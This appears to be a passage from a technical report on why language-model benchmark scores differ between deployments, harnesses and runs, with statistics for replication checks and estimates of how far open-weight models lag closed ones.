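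As with M2, MiniMax's developer guide requires programs to return the later M3.1-Flash model's reasoning to it. Artificial Analysis also passes reasoning back when it tests its DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reference with tools, and CAISI preserved it for GLM-5.2, as Z.ai recommended. A reference deployment for such a model therefore needs an interface that can carry the reasoning, and the recipe has to cover the client program as well as the server.

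Developers' recipes can even include parts of the harness, such as the prompt. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. Anyone reporting a reference mathematics score for GLM-5.2 has to decide whether that prompt is part of the model's recommended use or help with the test.

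### Different answers from the same setup

Even if an evaluator fixes all of these choices and sets the temperature to 0, the answers can still change from run to run. The rounding effects that make outputs differ between inference engines also occur within a single engine.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different sums for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A language model does billions of such additions, and their order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities in a batch than on its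 own.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a near-tie between two words in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs chose different words. Verma sent Qwen3-8B the same prompt by itself and in several batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer changed from the 58th token onwards, but in batches of 32 and 128 it didn't change.

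Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models at temperature 0 on twelve setups, which combined two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the AIME 2024 scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. When the engine did its arithmetic in 32 bits, the AIME scores didn't vary.

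The 9.15 points should be read with some caution. AIME has 30 problems, and if a fair coin decided whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation of the score would be 9.1 points. Independent changes in the answers could hardly produce more than that, so either some setups shifted many answers in the same direction or twelve setups were too few for a precise estimate. The models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the hardware varied, whereas a fixed reference deployment would keep it the same.

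*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with identical settings on 6,596 reworded versions of GSM8K problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If 2% of the outcomes change independently, that is 132 answers, and the score typically moves by √132, or about 11 answers, which is less than 0.2 percentage points. These changes nearly cancel out on a large test of short problems, but the score can vary much more on a test of 30 hard problems with long reasoning.

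Engineers can remove this variation by making the order of additions independent of the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines that do this, so that a token's output is identical down to the last bit wherever the token appears in a batch. DeepSeek had to give up some common methods of splitting one calculation among many processors and then recover the lost speed in other ways. With these routines, a score at temperature 0 is exactly repeatable, but other equally good orders of addition could have produced different scores.

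Many reasoning models aren't meant to run at temperature 0. Moonshot requires 1.0 for Kimi's reasoning mode, and Artificial Analysis uses 1.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At that setting, the reference score has to be an average over many runs, reported with an error margin. Yuan and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling whenever an evaluator has the resources, and 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature 0.

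### A reference by convention

A defender of the weights view can accept all of this and reply that a reference may be just a convention. The length of a steel bar depends on its temperature, so engineers state lengths at 20 °C. A one-metre bar is about 0.1 mm longer at 30 °C, but nobody thinks that the bar has no length of its own, or that its length at 20 °C is the true one. The convention works because everyone uses the same temperature and can reproduce it.

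The reply justifies reference scores, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. A score under a convention describes the weights under stated conditions, and a different reasonable convention could give a different number. The comparison with steel also makes benchmark scores seem easier to convert than they are. Temperature is a single quantity, and a simple formula converts a length from one temperature to another, but no formula converts a score from vLLM to SGLang or from an 8-bit cache to a 16-bit one. An evaluator who wants the score under other conditions has to run the benchmark again.

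A usable convention for a reference deployment has to specify the exact revision of the weights and chat template, the number formats of the weights, the cache and the arithmetic, the engine version with any patches, the hardware, and the parsers. It also has to set the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the context window and the output limit, and specify whether earlier reasoning goes back to the model. It should specify whether extra machinery, such as Moonshot's Enforcer or voting among several answers, is allowed. It also has to set the number of runs and how failed requests are handled.

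Evaluators who can't control the server can still fix and record part of the deployment. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used one host and one number format for each hosted model throughout, and recorded which host produced each answer. It kept them fixed because a host may serve one model name in several formats, and a change halfway through would look like an experimental result.

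The convention also needs a rule for changing references, because engines improve and people find bugs in references. An evaluator who silently repairs a reference changes every score that other people have expressed as a percentage of it. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis counted 24 of 103 endpoints as significantly below its references, and a different reference could have changed that number even if no host had changed anything. It is safer to give each reference a version number and rerun the endpoints when the reference changes. When Artificial Analysis revised its long-document test, it similarly gave the new test its own version number and warned that the raw scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

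## Reproducing a published score

A fixed recipe lets an outsider rerun a benchmark and see whether the developer's score comes back. When it doesn't, the gap alone doesn't show why. Let d* and h* be the developer's deployment and harness, and let d and h be the outsider's. Both results include some luck, written e* for the developer and e for the outsider. The published figure may also include an exaggeration x, for instance because the developer reported the best of several runs. Then

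published − measured = [S(w, d*, h*) − S(w, d*, h)] + [S(w, d*, h) − S(w, d, h)] + (e* − e) + x

The first bracket is the effect of the harness and the second is the effect of the deployment. Only x counts against the developer, and outsiders can't observe it. They can only estimate the other terms and see what is left, so they should consider an inflated claim last.

### An order for ruling out causes

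Noise is the easiest cause to check, because it takes only arithmetic. Epoch AI looked at four programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that they worded the prompt differently and had default temperatures between 0 and 1.0. With gpt-oss, such changes moved the average score by up to six points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs of one set-up. Noise is therefore enough to explain a gap of three or four points between two single runs on this test.

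If the gap is larger, the next step is to read the saved responses, which can show empty replies, answers that stop mid-sentence, or calls to tools that don't exist. A score below chance is another warning sign. Guessing gets 25% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. Its harness gives no points unless the answer appears as "Answer:" followed by a letter, and these models often failed to use that format. An evaluator can rescore saved responses under a looser rule without rerunning the model.

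An evaluator should check the rest of the harness before the deployment, because the harness can be changed without touching the server. This is easy if the developer has published its harness. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss disclosed neither the tools nor the agent program used for its scores with tool use, so Mavrin had to reconstruct them. Mavrin took 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier logs, gave them to gpt-oss-20b without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call. When asked directly, the model listed more than 170 tools, most of them made up, so Mavrin relied on the ones that also appeared in real calls.

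In the rebuilt harness, the model scored 91.7% on AIME 2025 with tools, against 90.4% published, and 53.3% on SWE-bench Verified at medium effort, against 53.2%. These results and the match at high effort would be hard to get by luck, but they don't prove that the two harnesses are the same. At high effort, Mavrin restarted runs that had overflowed the context window until the model finished, and OpenAI disclosed too little to tell whether it did the same.

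To test the deployment, the evaluator keeps the harness fixed and runs the same weights on another engine or host. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B with the original on vLLM. The original scored 57.2% and the 4-bit version scored 17.7%. The loss was much smaller when they spot-checked the same 4-bit file on a different engine, so they suspected a bug in vLLM rather than a badly quantized file.

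An inflated claim is the most likely explanation only if the score stays low on several separate deployments that follow the recipe and use the developer's harness.

### The size of harness effects

Harness effects tend to be larger on agent tasks than on question-and-answer tests. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, for example, a second language model plays the customer. *Rufus-Air*, a 2026 paper on training open models, used Claude Sonnet 5 for this role, while Artificial Analysis used a Qwen3 model. *Rufus-Air* reports that this choice alone can change a score by up to 23.7 points. The table compares this effect with those reported by Epoch AI, CAISI and Mavrin.

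| Change in the harness | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | 74–80%, not significant |
| Leaving out Z.ai's mathematics prompt | GLM-5.2, mathematics tests | 5–10% lower |
| Agent program | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Agent program | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Leaving out tools | gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025, medium effort | 18.3 points lower |
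| Model playing the customer | τ²-bench | Up to 23.7 points |

Most endpoints in Artificial Analysis' index come within a few percent of the reference. If an evaluator using one of these endpoints scores ten points below the published result on an agent benchmark, the harness is more likely to be the cause than the host.

The two agent-program figures are for 2025 models and would probably be smaller for today's best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on this benchmark. A better agent program could add at most three points to that score, although a bad one could still lower it a great deal.

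### Kimi K2 on vLLM

The engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM could inspect every step between the request and the answer, which most customers of a hosting provider can't do. The first test produced only 218 valid tool calls. Of the roughly 4,000 replies, 3,705 ended as ordinary text, about a thousand more than on Moonshot's API.

To find out where the requests went wrong, the engineer applied Kimi's chat template separately and sent the finished text to a lower-level vLLM interface, which doesn't apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the model could call tools on this engine, and the main fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

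vLLM traced the problem to a security rule. Kimi's template function took the instruction to open the assistant's turn as an undeclared extra option. vLLM passes on only the options that a function declares, so it dropped the instruction without an error message. The Kimi team fixed this by declaring the option in the model's files on Hugging Face.

The second fault appeared in conversations that already contained tool calls. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a structured list. The template handled only plain text, so it inserted the list's raw syntax into the prompt. The Kimi team changed the template to accept both forms.

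The third fault concerned the labels on tool calls. Kimi's format requires labels such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", and vLLM's parser then discarded the whole call. The model tended to do this when the conversation contained short labels from another system. Moonshot's API avoids the problem by rewriting old labels before the model sees them. People who download the weights don't get this step automatically.

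After the Kimi team updated the files, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but the share of attempted calls that were valid fell from 88% of 248 to 76% of 1,325. Most failures before the update were calls that were never made, so they didn't count as invalid. Anyone tracking only the share of valid calls would have concluded that the update made the endpoint worse.

It is also hard to assign fault for this failed reproduction, because vLLM's security rule was deliberate and Kimi's template worked on Moonshot's own service. The failure came from combining them. vLLM now advises users to take Kimi K2's files from after a certain revision, so two hosts can serve "Kimi K2" on the same engine and get different results because they downloaded the files on different days.

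### The replication check

An evaluator can look for deployment faults before measuring anything new. In a replication check, the evaluator uses its planned deployment to rerun a benchmark that has a published score. If the result matches that score, the evaluator moves on to tests that have no published result.

In spring 2026, CAISI served DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights on rented Nvidia processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. It also reproduced two scores for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. AIME 2026 is a useful addition because its solutions are long. CAISI also meant the checks to rule out configuration errors, but it gave no figure for how close a score had to be to the published one.

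How much such a check can rule out depends on its noise. If a model answers N questions with a probability p of being right on each, one run has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For 198 questions and p = 0.9, this is

√(0.9 × 0.1/198) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

That is the most one run can vary by chance at this accuracy. In practice, runs differ less because a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. The formula gives CAISI's error margins on the test, which are 2.0 points for GLM-5.2 at a score of 91.4% and 2.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90.4%.

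Suppose the evaluator treats the published score as exact and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. A result then has to be about 3.5 points too low before it fails the check. If SE is the standard error and δ the true loss, the chance of detecting the loss is about 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ/SE), which gives these figures:

| True loss in points | Chance of detection, 1 run | Chance of detection, 16 runs |
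|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9% | 30% |
| 1 | 12% | 59% |
| 2 | 24% | 98% |
| 5 | 76% | Over 99% |

The first row shows a realistic loss. Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.61 points on a set of about 20,000 questions. A single run of GPQA Diamond would flag a loss of that size in 9% of cases, hardly more often than it would flag a perfect deployment. A check like CAISI's can therefore rule out serious damage from quantization, but not small losses.

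Comparing answers question by question makes a check more sensitive. The evaluator counts the questions that only the reference got right, b, and those that only the new deployment got right, c. If the deployments are equally good, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to fall on either side. With b = 10 and c = 2, the chance of a split at least this unfavorable to the new deployment is 79/4,096, or 1.9%. The total scores differ by 8 questions, or 4 points. If the evaluator compared only the totals of two single runs at about 90%, the chance of a gap at least this large in the same direction would be about 9%, and most people would dismiss the gap as noise.

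Kübler and colleagues used this method to detect a loss of 0.3 points on a large set of questions. They also found that harmless changes, such as rerunning the model or using different processors, altered the marks on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, so a few changed answers are not a sign of damage. To save time, they suggest dropping questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. On a test of 12,032 questions, this removed nearly half of them and kept 86–89% of the changed answers in two comparisons. However, the method needs the reference's answer to each question, which a published average doesn't provide.

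Repeating a test doesn't reveal a fault that the test never triggers. GPQA Diamond consists of single multiple-choice questions without tools or long documents. The missing marker in Kimi K2's template could have affected the answers to these questions, but the other two faults occurred only in conversations that already contained tool calls. A deployment with those two faults could pass the check and still do badly as a programming agent.

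CAISI's checks have this gap, because it also used the servers for agent tasks. It notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, agent program and token budget. A tool-calling fault on its servers would also lower scores. But CAISI's explanation is supported by the fact that its remark also covers closed models, which it reached through commercial APIs.

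Rerunning several benchmarks makes it easier to locate a fault. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on models that generate text by diffusion, compares 18 published scores with its own reruns. The median difference was about two points, but two programming tests differed by roughly 13. In the rerun, Dream-7B, one of the models tested, scored 2.0 points above its published result on general knowledge, 2.3 below on school mathematics and 13.4 below on programming. A damaged deployment would probably have lowered more than one of these scores. *dQwen3.5* attributes the programming gap to how the developers' own scripts generate answers or clean them up before marking.

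### Choosing a host by its match with the claim

According to Epoch AI, evaluators who rent access instead of running their own servers have to try third-party hosts until one reproduces known scores, and then hope that it runs the model correctly. Epoch AI names this work as one of the main reasons evaluating open models takes so long. Its comparison of GLM-4.6 across hosts makes the caution understandable.

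But the search treats the developer's claim as correct, so it can't also test the claim. Suppose that the weights would average 75% on a benchmark, the developer claims 78%, and ten hosts all run the model properly. If one run has a standard error of 2 points, each host has a 6.7% chance of reaching 78%. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%

Half the time, the search would find a host that seems to confirm a false claim.

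In this example the mistake doesn't harm later measurements, because the lucky host is as good as the others. It matters only if the evaluator cites the match as independent confirmation of the developer's score. A fresh run on the chosen host would be better evidence. Better still, the evaluator can choose a host without looking at the published score, by checking that it returns complete replies and handles settings correctly, and then compare the scores.

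A published score that is too low can make a faulty host look correct. If the developer used a poor harness, a host with a moderate fault may come closer to the published score than one that runs the weights correctly.

### How well developers' claims hold up

Epoch's own runs agreed with eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores, which is reassuring, but the four open models are weaker evidence than they seem. If Epoch chose hosts for those models in the way it describes, that choice produced some of the agreement. This can't have happened with closed models such as GPT-5, which aren't available from many competing hosts.

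The four closed models in Epoch AI's comparison all have published scores slightly above Epoch's: GPT-5 by 1.2 points, Claude Opus 4.1 by 1.7, Grok 4 by 0.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.6. The average gap is 1.25 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 if the errors are independent. This is consistent with no exaggeration, but also with developers choosing settings that suit their models, since Epoch uses each API's default temperature and an empty system prompt.

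Epoch's test is also more lenient than it needs to be. Its standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though the developers used the same 198 questions. A test based only on the variation between runs could have detected smaller gaps.

A score can also be reproducible and still overstate what a model can do. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions had ended up in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a newer test. Contamination affects the weights, so a correct deployment will reproduce the inflated score.

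### What a published score should include

A model's name alone isn't enough to identify it. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, while Vals AI lists 96.4% for "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813". Anyone who overlooked the suffix would mistake the gap for a failed reproduction, but the model version and the harness both differed. The exact revision of the files matters too, as Kimi K2's template repairs show. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* (2026) gives a revision code for each open model that its authors ran themselves. Where a host didn't reveal the revision, the paper marks it as unavailable and doesn't present the run as exactly reproducible.

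A published score also needs the benchmark's version and the number of tasks run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but OpenAI ran 477 of them for its o3 and o4-mini models, CAISI uses 489, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on the results for the other 23. *Rufus-Air* leaves a published score out of its model comparisons if the benchmark version isn't named, even if the score comes from the model's developer.

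A list of settings should give the prompt, temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and output limit. Epoch's ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained unexplained because the prompt and temperature were missing, and Moonshot AI found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd scores that users reported. The settings Moonshot prints beside each of its reference scores take up only one row of a table.

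Reproducing a score on agent tasks also requires the agent program, its tool definitions and the name of any second model that plays a user or marks the answers. Mavrin's reconstruction would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had published the program and tool definitions. A token budget needs a counting rule, because programs count tokens differently. *Rollout Cards* (2026) catalogues such discrepancies, including one request that came to 130,213 tokens by one count and 260,421 by another. CAISI states that it counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and all input tokens at a further 2%.

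The score should come with the number of runs, its standard error and the treatment of failed requests, since nobody can judge a three-point gap without them. The marking rule also affects the score. *Rollout Cards* lists gaps of 10.5 to 14.9 points between published results for the same model and benchmark under different evaluation conventions. Publishing the responses lets others apply their own marking rule and compare results question by question, which detects small losses. Epoch AI publishes the full exchange and the mark for each question for most of the benchmarks it runs. Readers must first pass a test that keeps out automated programs, so that the questions don't leak into training data.

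## Comparing open models with closed ones

A tester can reach a closed model only through deployments that its developer runs or approves, because nobody else has the weights. They may reach an open model through a host that the model's developer has never dealt with. If that host has misconfigured something, the mistake lowers the open model's score.

Let O be the open model's weights and C the closed model's. The tester runs O on a host's deployment d, and C on its developer's deployment c. With d* as the open model's reference deployment, the measured gap is

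S(C, c, h) − S(O, d, h) = [S(C, c, h) − S(O, d*, h)] + [S(O, d*, h) − S(O, d, h)]

The first bracket compares the two models run as their developers intend, and the second is the host's shortfall from the reference deployment. A host can do much worse than that deployment but rarely does much better, so the second bracket tends to widen the gap between the models.

Bad hosting can lower an open model's score in the French government's public ranking of models. The ranking's website shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own question and asks which they prefer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site offered 104 models in February 2026, 29 of them proprietary, and got the answers through OpenRouter, Hugging Face's inference providers and other services that charge by the token. The ranking estimates a strength β for each model, such that model A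 beats model B with probability 1/(1 + e^(β_B − β_A)). Visitors can't tell a weak model from a badly hosted one. If a host spoils one answer in ten, an open model that would otherwise win half its votes wins only 45%, and its estimated strength falls.

A result from one bad host is poor evidence of how far behind open-model developers are, which is what most published comparisons try to estimate. One can argue that including the host's faults isn't a bias, because people who use open models do get them from third-party hosts, and to a customer a broken tool-call parser is as real a disadvantage as weaker weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But customers can change hosts and keep the model, and most hosts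 of popular models come close to the reference, so a result from one bad host is useful mainly to people who would have chosen that host.

### Estimates of the gap

Comparisons of open and closed models usually express the gap as a lag in months. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks used 8 private ones, whose questions the public can't see, and 9 public ones. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 measurements, the analysts estimated that the best open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag was shortest around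 R1's release and has grown since.

The method slightly favours whichever side has more models in the tests, usually the closed one, because the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a much shorter lag on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored as high as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lag for the same pair of models therefore depends on whether it is measured at the open model's release or today.

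Other estimates fall in between. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. Mozilla put Chinese open models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. CAISI estimated the lag for two models it ran on its own servers.

| Estimate | Open model | Lag in months | Tests |
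|---|---|---|---|
| 17-benchmark analysis | Several | 8–10 | 8 private benchmarks |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Several | 4–6 | 9 public benchmarks |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | Five domains, mostly public benchmarks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | Four domains, mostly public benchmarks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Cybersecurity |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index |

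The models and tests differ from row to row, so the shorter lag in December doesn't show that open models are catching up.

### Why private tests show a larger gap

The 17-benchmark analysts suggest that faulty hosting may explain part of the difference between private and public tests. A question sent to a developer's API can end up in the developer's logs, and later in its training data. Testers with secret questions therefore often avoid the APIs of Chinese developers and use third-party hosts that promise to store nothing. The analysts do this for their own private benchmark, and they say that Epoch AI does the same for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, as does the evaluator METR for its tests of long tasks. If those hosts have subtle faults, open models will score too low specifically on private tests.

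To test a closed model, testers must send their secret questions to its developer or an approved platform. Any leak would raise the closed model's score and further widen the gap between closed and open models on private benchmarks. The analysts note that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material and that tasks from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, have passed through developers' APIs.

The rival explanation is that developers of open models train towards public tests. They may train on similar questions or fail to filter the real ones out of their training data, and either would make the gap between open and closed models on those tests look too small. The analysts think something like this is happening. Many scores on their older public benchmarks were also reported by the developers themselves, who tend to choose favourable settings.

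CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro helps to separate these explanations. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, after a replication check, and committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. It found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two sets of tests therefore differed by about six months, even though no third-party host was involved.

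The individual results show where V4 Pro fell behind. The last column gives the difference between each pair of scores on CAISI's capability scale, which makes the benchmarks comparable. A 200-point lead on that scale means three times the odds of solving a task, and a negative number means V4 Pro was ahead.

| Benchmark | Access | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Lead of Opus 4.6 in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
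| ARC-AGI-2: abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 126 |
| PortBench: translating programs | Private | 44% | 60% | 118 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking | Public | 32% | 46% | 108 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repair | Public | 74% | 79% | 51 |
| GPQA Diamond: science | Public | 90% | 91% | 21 |
| FrontierScience: science | Public | 74% | 72% | −18 |
| Three mathematics tests | Public | 96–97% | 92–95% | −43 to −188 |

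CAISI ran two software engineering tests, the well-known public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench, on the same servers with the same agent program. Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek's V4 Pro is more than twice as large on PortBench, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained towards SWE-bench Verified. But the lead is also large on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek's report doesn't include that benchmark, so models may do less well on tests their developers haven't focused on. V4 Pro may also be better at mathematics than at hacking for ordinary reasons. The results count against hosting as the main cause of the gap, but they don't prove that DeepSeek trained on public questions.

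### How many months a host's fault could add

CAISI's scale also allows a rough estimate of how much a faulty host could add. CAISI assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). Suppose a host loses some of the correct answers, so that the measured accuracy falls from p to kp. If all tasks on the test are equally hard, the model's estimated capability falls by

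200 × log₃[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))] points

A loss of 5% of correct answers means k = 0.95. This is realistic, since a tester picking one of Artificial Analysis' 25 GLM-5.3 endpoints at random would get 94.5% of the reference score on average. At 74% accuracy, the score falls to 70.3% and the odds from 2.85 to 2.37, a loss of 34 points. At 97%, the score falls to 92.2% and the odds from 32.3 to 11.7, a loss of 184 points. The second loss is much larger because the share of wrong answers more than doubles, from 3% to 7.9%.

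Converting points to months requires a rate of progress. V4 Pro scored 800 points, roughly GPT-5's level, and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 about eight months after GPT-5. That is a gain of 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month. But GPT-5.5 may have been an unusually large jump. Opus 4.6 scored 999 about six months after GPT-5, which gives only 33 points a month.

| Accuracy before the loss | Points lost | Months at 58 points a month | Months at 33 points a month |
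|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 14 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 74% | 34 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 77 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 97% | 184 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

In CAISI's tests, leaving out Z.ai's prompt lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%. For a model at 97%, a drop of that size means a loss of between 184 and 282 points, and a host that drops part of a prompt could cause the same loss. A lag estimated only from an easy mathematics test could therefore be wrong by several months because of a minor fault.

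CAISI's overall estimate is more robust because mathematics gets only one-fifth of the weight for V4 Pro. With the task difficulties held fixed, the estimate is the capability at which the expected weighted number of solved tasks equals the observed number. If V4 Pro lost 5% of its correct answers on all nine benchmarks, and the tasks within each benchmark were equally hard, its overall score would fall by about 33 points, adding 0.6 to 1.0 months to the lag. A fall of 184 points would require V4 Pro to lose far more than 5% of its correct answers on the harder benchmarks, so those benchmarks keep the overall estimate from dropping that far.

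The tasks in a real benchmark vary in difficulty. A model always solves some of them and never solves others, so its score responds less to a change in capability, and a given loss of answers corresponds to more points. If this halved the score's sensitivity, the 5% loss would correspond to about 66 points, or 1.2 to 2.0 months.

The same model can be used to estimate what share of correct answers a host would have to lose to explain the whole difference between private and public tests, which is about four months, or 130 to 230 points. With V4 Pro's scores and equally hard tasks, the share is between a fifth and a third. A smaller loss would be enough if the tasks vary widely in difficulty, and the analysts' estimates in months may not be exactly comparable with CAISI's. But only 7 of the 71 endpoints in Artificial Analysis' listings lost more than a tenth of the reference score, and careful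 testers try to avoid such hosts. Hosting faults could plausibly add a month or two to the gap on private tests, but they are unlikely to account for all four months.

### Closed endpoints vary too

A closed model's score also belongs to a deployment, and bugs in that deployment can lower the quality of the model's answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a larger effect from 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic eventually found three bugs in a service that ran on three hardware platforms, with symptoms that differed between them. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Anthropic denied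 ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand.

If the affected answers were 10 points less accurate than the others, a benchmark run in that hour would have scored only 1.6 points too low, and most evaluators would have dismissed the difference as noise. An evaluator who suspects a fault in an open model's host can run the same weights on another host. With a closed model, the evaluator may be able to try another approved platform but otherwise has to wait for the developer to fix the fault.

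The product people use can also get worse while the API stays the same. In March and April 2026, three changes to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code led to six weeks of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the API nor the weights were affected. A benchmark run through the API would not have shown the problem.

Some closed models also seem to receive text that the tester never sent. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for today's date without a system prompt and compared the number of input tokens billed. The bill showed 12 tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. From the second call on, 1,152 of Grok's tokens came from a cache, so the same text preceded every question. Four GPT-5-series models knew the correct date although the bill covered only the question, so they must have received the date without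 it being billed.

Parikh sent these requests through OpenRouter and can't tell whether OpenRouter or the developer added the text. The study also didn't measure the text's effect on benchmark scores. Still, a tester who leaves the system prompt blank for both models may be comparing an open model with no instructions to a closed one with a thousand tokens of them.

Government testers can get access to deployments of closed models that the public can't. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of Claude and GPT models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. That makes sense when the open model has no such safeguards on the tester's own servers, but the closed models may score higher than they would for a customer. Access to an open model can be restricted too. When *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary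 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The hosting setup limited the choice of tests, and K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Prices from one deployment and scores from another

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones, but published cost comparisons may combine figures from different deployments. An endpoint's cost for a task is

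cost = a × (new input tokens) + b × (cached input tokens) + c × (output tokens)

where a, b and c are its prices per token. Cached tokens are input that the server has already processed and can reuse. If the prices come from the developer's API and the token counts and scores come from another deployment, the result describes a service that nobody has tested.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both models solved. It counted tokens on its own servers but used DeepSeek's prices. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. If a host charged twice DeepSeek's prices, the largest saving would fall to 6%. Galaxy found hosts charging up to four times DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro, and Parikh found that prices for a single open model differed by up to thirtyfold between hosts.

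*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar comparison for simulated cyberattacks that use 100 million tokens each. It puts the cost of one run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere and warns that real costs may differ.

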